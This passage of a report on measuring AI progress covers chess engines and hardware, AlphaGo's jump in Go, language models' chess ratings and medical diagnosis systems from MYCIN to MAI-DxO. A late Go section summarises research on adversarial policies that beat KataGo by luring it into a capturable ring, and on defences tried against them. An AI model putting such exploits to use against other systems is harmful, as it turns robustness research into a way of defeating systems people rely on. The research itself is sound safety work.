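Running an old engine on new hardware was harder. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* had offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for a convincing experiment, on the grounds that chess has an unusually long history and clear measures of performance, even if it isn't the most relevant domain for future AI. Hippke tested Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. The result shows a huge gap in strength but not its size, because the Elo formula needs at least an occasional draw.

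Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart. Version 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computing power as version 13 to play equally well. Over the same years, good home computers became eight times as fast. Hippke concludes that hardware explains 30 to 50% of the progress and algorithms 50 to 70%. He gets hardware's share by dividing the 189 points that version 3 gained from the faster machine by the rating gap between the versions, which was 379 points on one list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. But Stockfish's tests compare versions on equal hardware, so the total progress should be that gap plus the gain from faster machines. Counting doublings of computing power avoids this problem. The better software was worth five doublings and the hardware supplied three, so hardware's share is three eighths. These results come from games of 30 seconds or less,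 and longer games might give a different split.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested old and new software on both old and new hardware in a field other than chess. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) covers programs for SAT, the problem of finding true or false values for variables that make a logical formula true. The researchers ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a Pentium III from 1999 and on a server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

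| Average number solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine, and Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. Replacing only the computer added 27 solved problems, and replacing only the solvers added 41. If the two gains simply added up, the new solvers on the new computer would have solved 121 problems, but they solved 191. About half of the total improvement therefore appears only when both change, and can't be credited to either one alone. The solver that won the 2019 competition did worst of the three new ones on the old machine, perhaps because its programmers had tuned it for modern hardware. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, so it gained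 almost nothing from 20 years of faster computers.

Something similar is probably true of chess. Hippke explains that developers test changes to Stockfish by playing thousands of very fast games. On 1997 computers, this testing would have taken far longer. So although Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 PC, nobody in 1997 was in a good position to write it. An estimate that software was worth ten years of hardware progress doesn't show that programmers could have made the same progress without faster computers.

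### Neural networks with and without search

AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind presented in 2017, replaced most of the hand-written parts of a chess engine. It was given the rules of chess and learned everything else by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a policy, which rates how promising each move is, and a value, which estimates who is likely to win. Instead of alpha-beta, AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its time on the moves the network rates highly. It examines far fewer positions than a classical engine but uses much more computation on each one.

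In the 100-game match that DeepMind published, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. They played on unequal hardware, with AlphaZero on Google's own neural-network chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors. The 64% score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, or two years of progress on the Swedish list. Deep learning's first big success in chess therefore looked much like a normal step in the rating series, and a forecaster watching only the ratings would have missed that the playing strength came from an almost entirely new source.

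Stockfish, now the strongest engine in the world, took up neural networks in a different way. Since 2020 it has used an NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network", to score positions inside a classical, hand-written alpha-beta search. The network is small, and a single move changes only a few of its inputs, so the engine can adjust the previous result instead of starting over. That makes it fast enough to score millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network in Stockfish 16 was trained on the scores of an earlier Stockfish that still used human chess heuristics.

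This hybrid has kept its lead over AlphaZero's open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero. In early 2026, Schröder noted in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* that Stockfish had won the last six finals between the two in TCEC, the main engine championship. Schröder, who wrote the Rebel engine that lost those 1,000 games, asked whether the contest was fair. Stockfish could use up to 512 processor threads, while Leela had eight graphics cards. The question has no neutral answer because the two programs need different kinds of chip. The problem is worse on old hardware. Hippke found that Leela loses more strength than Stockfish 8 on slow processors, and that some machines might be unable to run a large network.

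Ruoss and colleagues found that even a modest search added more than 400 rating points to the strength of the network alone in both AlphaZero and Leela. In a tournament among 11 engines, AlphaZero's value network had a rating of 1992 when used only to pick the move that leads to the best next position. With 400 steps of tree search per move, AlphaZero reached 2470. The same search raised Leela from 2418 to 2858.

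In their main experiment, they tried to replace search altogether. They took ten million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion examples. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, to predict these estimates. To choose a move, the network rates each legal move once and plays the best, without searching ahead. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles and had a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in blitz games against people on Lichess.

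Against other programs on the same site, the same network rated only 2299. The gap of almost 600 points has several possible causes. People usually resign in hopeless positions, but programs play on, and the network sometimes makes aimless moves in a won game instead of finishing it. To limit this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose between moves when the network's five best options all looked completely winning. Programs may also punish occasional tactical mistakes that people overlook. Finally, few people on Lichess play against bots, so few games link the two groups' ratings. This is the problem of separate pools described in the first section, even though both groups here play on one website and are rated with one formula.

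The searchless network still depends on search, but the search happens earlier, when the training data is produced. Producing that data took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on a single processor. The network was still weaker than Stockfish, which had a rating of 2711 in the tournament. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team (2024) aimed for playing strength instead of imitation. Ruoss and colleagues report that the resulting networks play better than plain transformers of similar size while needing less computation. Both projects make it difficult to link ratings to hardware. Positions searched per second was a good measure of the computing power behind Deep Blue, but most of the computing for a trained network takes place before its first game.

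### Language models at the board

General language models use the same type of network as Ruoss and colleagues, but they are usually far larger and trained mainly on text. Their chess ratings depend heavily on the rules of the test.

| Test | Top language model | Rating | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1755 | Sees all moves so far; plays bots on Lichess |
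| Kaggle Game Arena, August 2025 | o3 | 1686 | Text only, no tools, no check of moves |
| LLM Chess, December 2025 | o3 at low effort | 758 | May ask for the board and the legal moves; three attempts |
| AI Chess Leaderboard, April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1869 | Separate table for models that reason first |

The Game Arena ratings are estimates on the human scale from Chessdom, a chess news site. Models played more than 40 games against each opponent, and Grok 4 came second with 1395. Google, which set up the contest with the data-science site Kaggle, explains in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that it bases the final ranking on these all-play-all games, not the televised knockout. By February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led that chess table, according to HKU SPACE's repost of Google's announcement, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026). The April 2026 figure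 is from Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, a newsletter that lists only the leader and the number of models. A second table on the same site, for models that simply continue the game, had Gemini 3 Pro first at 1810.

The two results for o3 are more than 900 points apart. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) reports the lower one. Its test was easier in some ways, because a model could ask for a picture of the board and a list of legal moves before each turn. But the model didn't see the earlier moves of the game, had to make its requests in a fixed format, and lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid answer. In the games used for the ratings, technical failures such as timeouts also counted against it. The rating scale was also different. It was based on a commercial engine, Dragon 1, whose weakest setting corresponds to about 250 on Chess.com, with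 each level adding 125 points. A rating of 758 is slightly above average on that site.

Before playing the engine, models had to play an opponent that chose its moves at random. Only reasoning models scored above 50%. Non-reasoning models checkmated the random player in 0.7% of their games on average, and in 71.9% they lost because they broke the format or failed to produce a legal move. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games and lost 24.4% through such errors. One model, o3 at medium effort, won all 30 of its games. These failures reflect difficulty following instructions over a long exchange as much as weakness at chess. A classical engine can't fail this way, because its move generator produces only legal moves.

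The gap between these results and the best engines is hard to state exactly because no single list covers both. On the blitz list of CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, Stockfish 14 had a rating of 3745 in 2021. If that scale were the same as the one that puts Gemini at 1869, the formula would give Gemini about one point in 49,000 games. Engines have improved since 2021. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (28th February)* (2026) puts Stockfish 18 at 4103, but on a list for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position of the pieces. CCRL keeps separate lists for standard chess, for variants and for different time limits (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*), so even an engine's rating should be given with the name of its list.

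Friedel (2026), a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, argues in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* that it won't be. He thinks that chess is a draw with best play and that an engine rated about 4000 can always reach one. The 4103 rating doesn't refute him, because it comes from a different variant and a different rating list. His reasoning about draws has some support. Schröder (2026) reported in January, in *Diary STC rating list*, that the newest Stockfish drew 62% of its games against other strong engines in a test of 27,000 games. If draws keep becoming more common, ratings will level off even if hardware and software improve as fast as before. This would happen because of the nature of chess and would not show that AI progress had slowed.

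### Why the newest systems are far below the line

Without search, the 270-million-parameter transformer scored more than 500 points higher than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct against the same pool of bots, so the type of network isn't what holds language models back. The transformer was trained on billions of positions, with a strong engine's evaluation of every move. Chess is a tiny part of a language model's training text, mostly as records of games between people, and developers have little commercial reason to change that. A language model must also work out from text where the pieces are, and it has no search routine to catch its mistakes. A reasoning model can try out a few variations in words, but far fewer than an engine does.

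Chess skill doesn't keep pace with general ability in language models either. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older and generally weaker model than GPT-4, could play whole games at a rating of 1755, while Ruoss and colleagues left GPT-4 out because earlier tests had found that it struggled to avoid illegal moves. One likely reason is that the older model was well suited to continuing a game record, which resembles text in its training data. Reasoning seems to have changed this since then. In the LLM Chess test, models did better with more reasoning, and the higher of the two April 2026 figures is also for models that reason first. The figures come from too many different tests to give a rate of improvement, and stronger models have come out since April.

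All these ratings also depend on a ban on chess programs in the harness. Stockfish plays with its search, and on some lists also with opening books and endgame tables, so the comparison is between a model without chess tools and a complete engine.

If the series tracks the best chess result from any kind of AI, language models are too weak to set a record. The line keeps rising with Stockfish even as the rest of the field turns to other systems. If the series tracks the most advanced AI systems of each period, it falls by well over 1,000 points when language models replace engines. Both versions use correct ratings. A forecaster who took the Swedish list's record of 3529 in 2019 and added 54 points a year would have predicted about 3,900 for 2026, which is plausible for Stockfish but about 2,000 points too high for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

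## Go: how large the jump to deep learning was

Neural networks barely changed the trend in chess ratings, since AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish equaled only about two years of ordinary progress. The jump in Go looks much larger. In 2015 the best Go programs played like strong amateurs, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined deep networks with search, beat one of the best players in the world. But the size of the jump depends on which earlier programs one includes in the trend and which of AlphaGo's machines one counts. The published ratings support estimates from one year of progress to about thirty.

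### Why chess methods failed

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player who completely surrounds a group of stones captures it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that presented AlphaGo, gives the number of legal moves per turn as about 250 in Go and 35 in chess. Looking four turns ahead therefore means considering about 3.9 billion positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Perfect alpha-beta pruning would reduce these to about 125,000 and 2,450.

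The bigger problem was scoring the positions at the end of the search. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces and get a roughly correct score. In Go all stones are worth the same, and whether a group is safe may depend on a fight that takes dozens more moves. Nobody managed to write a quick formula that estimated this well, and searching deeper doesn't help much if the scores at the end are wrong.

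### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can do without such a formula. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end with quick, partly random moves, and sees who wins. One of these playouts, called a rollout, is nearly worthless as evidence, but the average of thousands is informative. The program repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, it follows the moves already in its tree, preferring those that have done well or that it has rarely tried.
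2. **Expansion.** When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. **Evaluation.** It plays a rollout from there to the end of the game.
4. **Backup.** It goes back along the path and adds the result to the record of every move on it.

When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The selection step has to balance moves that look good against moves it knows little about. AlphaGo picks the move with the highest value of

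Q + c × P × √N/(1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, n is how often the program has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, P is an advance estimate of how promising the move is, and c is a constant. Suppose two moves both have P = 0.5, and c is 1 (all the figures here are invented). The program has tried move A 60 times and won 60% of the rollouts, and has tried B four times and won half. A scores 0.6 + 0.07 and B scores 0.5 + 0.8, so B gets the next try. If B still wins only half after 40 tries, A scores 0.68 and B 0.62, and the program goes back to A. Most of the effort ends up on the moves that keep winning.

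UCT, an influential form of Monte Carlo tree search, dates from 2006. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, lists as one reason for progress that UCT made extra processors useful again, because a program can run many rollouts in parallel. Go programs could now improve with faster hardware, as chess programs had for decades.

The ranks on KGS, an online Go server, give a rough record of what followed. Weaker players have kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu as a player improves, and stronger amateurs have dan ranks, which count up from 1 dan.

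| Date | Program | Rank on KGS | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before MCTS | GnuGo | 5 kyu | Older search methods |
| 2011 | Zen | 5 dan | MCTS |
| 2015 | Crazy Stone and Zen | 6 dan | MCTS |
| January 2016 | Facebook's darkfmcts3 | 5 dan | MCTS with deep networks |
| January 2016 | Zen19X, an experimental Zen | 7 dan, briefly | MCTS, reportedly with neural networks |

If GnuGo's rank is taken as the level of 2006, the best programs gained nine ranks in the first five years of MCTS and only one in the next four. Deep learning did not contribute to the nine-rank gain, because Go programmers only began to consider deep networks in late 2014. The best MCTS programs of 2015 did use some machine learning, though, guiding their search with simple trained models of expert moves.

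### AlphaGo's matches and ratings

AlphaGo added two kinds of deep network to MCTS. DeepMind trained a policy network to predict the next move in 28 million positions from games by strong amateurs, and its output supplied P in the formula above. AlphaGo evaluated positions at the edge of the tree by averaging the result of a rollout and a value network's estimate of who would win.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. An improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

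Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament between Go programs, because matches against two people don't show how far AlphaGo was ahead of other programs. Running on one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. That result is too one-sided to measure the gap, as with Rebel's 1,000 losses to Stockfish, so the tournament also included weakened versions of AlphaGo, which won some games against Crazy Stone and lost others. AlphaGo also won 77% of separate games in which Crazy Stone received four handicap stones, equivalent to three free moves under the rules used.

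The handicap games provide a check on the ratings. Go players usually treat one free move as about one rank, and a 77% score corresponds to a lead of 210 points, or about one more rank. Together, these make AlphaGo roughly four ranks stronger than Crazy Stone. AlphaGo was rated 2890 and Crazy Stone 1929, a gap of 961 points. Silver and colleagues equate one dan on KGS with about 230 points, so the rating gap is also about four ranks.

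### Years of progress at once

A gain of 961 points could be a decade of progress in one field and a year's in another, so points alone don't show whether AlphaGo broke the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate, as the group's chess study does, and calls 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and 100 or more a large one. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* reports ten events with jumps clearly above 100 years and five more between 10 and 100. The group looked for cases that were likely to be jumps, so these counts don't show how common jumps are. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes them as quite rare.

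For Go, the calculation is

years at once = (new rating - old record)/(points gained per year before)

In the AlphaGo tournament, GnuGo was rated 431 and Crazy Stone 1929. That difference of 1,498 points is 166 points a year if progress is measured over nine years starting in 2006. At that rate, the 961-point lead over Crazy Stone that AlphaGo had on one machine equals 5.8 years of progress. This is more than the largest jump in the Swedish chess ratings, which was four years, but well short of AI Impacts' figure of ten years.

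But progress in those nine years was uneven. If one dan is 230 points, Zen's 5 dan in 2011 corresponds to about 1,700 points, so programs gained about 254 points a year up to 2011 and 58 a year after that. The result depends as much on the choice of rate as on the choice of machine.

| Version of AlphaGo | Rating | Years at the 2006–2011 rate | Years at the 2006–2015 rate | Years at the 2011–2015 rate |
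|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 graphics chip (GPU), 48 processors | 2181 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 8 GPUs, 48 processors | 2890 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| 176 GPUs, 1,202 processors | 3140 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| Version that beat Lee Sedol, 48 of Google's own chips | 3739 | 7 | 11 | 31 |

The slow rate in the last column is very uncertain because it depends on a single change of rank. A program that goes from 5 to 6 dan may have gained anything from a few rating points to almost two ranks. The jump to the single-machine AlphaGo would equal about eight years of progress if the program gained almost two ranks in those four years, but centuries if it gained only a few points. More frequent data, with ratings instead of whole ranks, would narrow this range.

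AlphaGo was a large jump from the level where progress had slowed down, but it looks much less surprising against the faster trend of the first MCTS years. Extending that trend from 2011 to 2015 gives a rating of about 2,700. AlphaGo on one machine was less than a year ahead of the trend, and the version on many machines was less than two years ahead. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend of the time and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years, which was one year off.

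The record after AlphaGo also has few data points. DeepMind's published versions rose from an Elo rating of 3144 in October 2015 to 5185 in October 2017, or about 1,000 points a year. If DeepMind had entered every test version on the KGS Go server, the record might have shown a very steep but continuous rise instead of a few large jumps.

### Hardware, effort and surprise

In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, the AI policy and forecasting researcher Miles Brundage questioned how large the jump was. He pointed out that AlphaGo had far more computing power than earlier programs. Crazy Stone used 32 processors and no GPUs in a tournament, while the largest AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. He judged the single-GPU version only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no better than the newest Zen19X. He also noted that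 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, against one or two on Facebook's program. He would keep separate records for small and large projects, to avoid comparing a big company's cluster with a hobbyist's machine.

His point about the one-GPU version is weaker than it looks. That version was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, which means an expected score of 81%. Its rating also comes only from games between versions of AlphaGo, played at two seconds a move instead of five. DeepMind later warned that relying on such games alone makes AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. If it also exaggerates the gaps between versions, the one-GPU AlphaGo was stronger than its rating of 2181. A second GPU added 557 points, two more added 112 and the next four added only 40, so a single GPU was probably a bottleneck for a program tuned to run on eight.

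Hardware wasn't enough without the right program either. Facebook's darkfmcts3 ran on up to 64 GPUs, eight times as many as single-machine AlphaGo, but reached only 5 dan. When Silver and colleagues switched off both of AlphaGo's networks, its rating fell from 2890 to 1457, below Crazy Stone's. This doesn't separate the effect of hardware from that of ideas, because AlphaGo used its GPUs only to run the networks, which would have been too slow without them. The SAT solvers in the previous section showed the same pattern.

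Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, draws the opposite lesson from AlphaGo. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology and still broke the trend in Go performance. The many gradual steps one could list as leading to it wouldn't form a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. He takes this as evidence that AI in general could also improve very suddenly.

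The two arguments are mostly compatible. Brundage also thinks the new ideas explain only part of the gain, and he accepts that AlphaGo may have come a few years early, judging by the reported ranks. They differ mainly on whether people could have predicted it. Brundage says forecasters should have expected some acceleration once a rich company took up the problem. Michael Bowling, who worked on computer poker, had told him in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away, while Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade.

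Adjusting for hardware and effort helps explain the jump in hindsight, but it would have helped a forecaster in 2014 only if they had also predicted that DeepMind would spend so much on Go. The ranks contained no information about that spending, so the jump after the slow years was real for anyone forecasting from the ranks alone.

### What the network and the search contribute

AlphaGo's ratings suggest that it needed both deep learning and search, although it is often described as a victory of deep learning over search. The policy network alone was rated 1517, and the search without networks was rated 1457. Combined with the value network, they reached 2890. Either the policy network or the search alone would have lost to Crazy Stone, a conventional MCTS program.

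The gap is even wider for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor. DeepMind (2017) trained it without human games, so it started with random play and learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) compares its ratings with those of earlier versions.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3055 |
| AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, with search | 3144 |
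| AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, with search | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5185 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which ran on 176 GPUs. Adding five seconds of search per move raised the network's rating by 2,130 Elo points.

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating can't be divided into 3,055 points from the network and 2,130 from search, partly because an Elo scale has no natural zero, but more importantly because the network learned from search. For every move of a training game, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 rounds of tree search, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of the game. The improved network then made the search stronger, which produced better training data. So even when the network plays without search, its strength depends on the search used in training, as with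 the searchless chess network in the previous section.

The hardware used in a match understates the computing power behind AlphaGo Zero. It ran on four of Google's chips and won 100–0 against the version that beat Lee Sedol, which used 48. But before that match, AlphaGo Zero had played 4.9 million games against itself, at about 0.4 seconds a move. At 150 moves a game, that is more than nine years of thinking time, which DeepMind fitted into three days by running many games at once. Better network design also helped. With the training data held fixed, one change to the layers added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600.

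So for AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, one can't divide the whole improvement between search and deep learning, though one can measure how much a particular network gains from a particular amount of search.

### Programs that beat KataGo and lose to amateurs

All the calculations above assume that one number can describe how strong a Go program is. In ordinary play, that number predicts results well. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over its predecessor, AlphaGo Master, predicts a score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games. But later research found opponents against which ratings do not predict results at all.

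In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which uses the same kind of training as AlphaGo Zero. They trained an adversary program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond, and it learned only to beat KataGo, not to play Go well. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

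The adversary won over 97% of its games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The adversary wins by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around some of the adversary's own, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat of capture until it is too late. Human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

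Amateurs can beat the adversary, however. KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, so a chain of opponents would put the adversary above everyone. This is an extreme form of the failure of transitivity described in the first section. No single rating fits the adversary's results, because its rating would be about 600 points above KataGo's based on their games alone, but below the amateurs' ratings based on its games with them.

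KataGo's developer began adding positions with such rings to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo was safe against the original adversary, but a new one that used a larger ring beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched more than 65,000 positions per move. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games with an unrelated trick, though it won less often when KataGo searched more positions.

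For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn over nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then won 81% of its games at a moderate level of search. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, but ring attacks also beat the transformer. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents with the same blind spots. People can easily learn to defend against these attacks.

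AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone isn't in doubt, because neither program had been trained to exploit the other. But a program that gains 2,000 points in ordinary play can still fail at things weaker players can do. KataGo, for example, makes a mistake that an amateur would avoid.

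## Medical diagnosis: expert systems and language models

Unlike the rules of chess and Go, the task that researchers call medical diagnosis has changed a great deal over half a century. In a 1982 test, a person read each case and typed in a list of coded findings, and the program worked out which diseases explained them. In a 2025 test, the program started with two or three sentences about the patient and had to ask for everything else. Both tests used cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and produced a percentage of correct diagnoses, so a forecaster could easily plot the results on one trend line even though the tasks differed.

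### How MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 weighed evidence

MYCIN, the Stanford expert system described in the first section, advised physicians on blood infections and later on meningitis. The specialists who supplied its rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", so its builders gave most rules a certainty factor, a number between -1 and +1. Shortliffe (1976) prints several rules in English in *Details of the Consultation System*. According to rule 37, if an unidentified organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

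Suppose the physician is sure about the stain and the oxygen but only 0.7 certain about the shape. MYCIN takes the least certain condition and multiplies it by the rule's own factor, which gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Now a second rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5. For two positive factors X and Y, the combined certainty is

X + Y × (1 - X)

or 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.78. The second rule has closed half the gap between 0.56 and certainty. If a third rule counts against the conclusion with -0.3, MYCIN divides the sum of the two factors by 1 minus the smaller of their sizes. That is 0.48/0.7, or about 0.69.

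MYCIN's certainty factors don't behave like probabilities, although they look like them. Ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each combine to 0.89, even if all ten rest on nearly the same observation. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, by MYCIN's builders, acknowledges how fast the total climbs and explains that some factors include how harmful a mistake would be. For example, the bacterium *Pseudomonas* gets extra weight in a burned patient because it often kills and resists most common antibiotics. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) later showed that the original definition of the factors contradicts the formulas for combining them. The builders had noticed many of the flaws by 1976 but kept the scheme, largely because MYCIN still made good decisions.

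INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered all of internal medicine. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (1982), Miller, Pople and Myers describe a knowledge base of over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. Each link between a finding and a disease has one weight for how strongly the finding suggests the disease and another for how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also has a weight for how important it is to explain.

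The published profile of alcoholic hepatitis shows how the scoring works. A patient has jaundice (4 points), spider-shaped blood vessels in the skin (10), a history of alcoholism (10) and a liver biopsy with a typical kind of cell damage called Mallory bodies (20), for a total of 44. The score drops by 15 because most people with the disease have a fever and this patient doesn't. It drops by another 10 if the patient also has a finding of medium importance that alcoholic hepatitis can't explain, leaving 19.

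A disease's score was meaningful only in comparison with the scores of competing diseases. INTERNIST-1 counted two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. The program accepted the leading disease if it was at least 90 points ahead, and otherwise asked more questions. After accepting a diagnosis, it set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again with the rest, which allowed it to find several diseases in one patient. But it could never take back a diagnosis, and like MYCIN it could count related evidence twice. For example, excess bilirubin in the blood usually also shows up in the urine, and INTERNIST-1 awarded points for both.

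### The blinded test of MYCIN

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested how well MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis before the laboratory had identified the cause. A physician who didn't know the program's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital. For each case, the researchers collected ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. These eight people worked from the same written summaries as MYCIN and could use any textbook, with no time limit.

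Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists, 57.5% for the actual treatments and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection.

The test was carefully designed but small. The best Stanford specialist got 62.5%, two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, but that group included a medical student, who scored lowest, so the result is weak evidence that MYCIN was better than the specialists.

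The 65% measures how often experts approved of a treatment, not how often a diagnosis was correct. The experts disagreed with each other so much that no prescriber could have scored 100%. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone. Four of the experts would have done the same, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's choice.

### INTERNIST-1 on the journal's case conferences

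The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital since 1923. In each one, an expert called the discussant reasons through a real patient's puzzling case, and then the pathologist reveals the diagnosis. Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on conferences from 1969 because they had already used cases from other years to improve the program. They compared its diagnoses with those of the hospital's clinicians and of the discussants.

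| Of 43 major diagnoses in 19 cases | INTERNIST-1 | Clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, first on an undecided list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diseases named that the patient didn't have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 therefore found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, or 58%. The clinicians found 65% and the discussants 81%.

Miller and colleagues had looked at 42 cases and kept only the 19 in which the knowledge base contained every major diagnosis. They reasoned that the program can't name a disease missing from its knowledge base, and that the excluded diseases were no rarer or more complex than the others. This selection is fair for testing the reasoning method but too generous for estimating how INTERNIST-1 would do on new patients. The knowledge base covered an estimated 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine,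 so on unselected cases the program would probably have found 41 to 44% of diagnoses, if it did equally well on the ones it covered. The researchers concluded that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use.

### Language models on the same journal's cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of the journal's cases, published between 2017 and 2025, into interactive exercises. The diagnostician, either a doctor or a program, gets a short summary and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case acts as gatekeeper and reveals a finding only when the diagnostician asks for it. If the diagnostician orders a test that the original doctors never did, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant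 to the diagnosis.

Another language model, o3, grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 or higher counts as correct. A 4 means the core disease is right and treatment would be largely the same, even if a detail is missing. Physicians at Microsoft, where the study was done, checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five, mostly because they thought the model was too strict.

The researchers also built MAI-DxO, a harness in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks for errors.

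| Diagnostician | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cost-conscious setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

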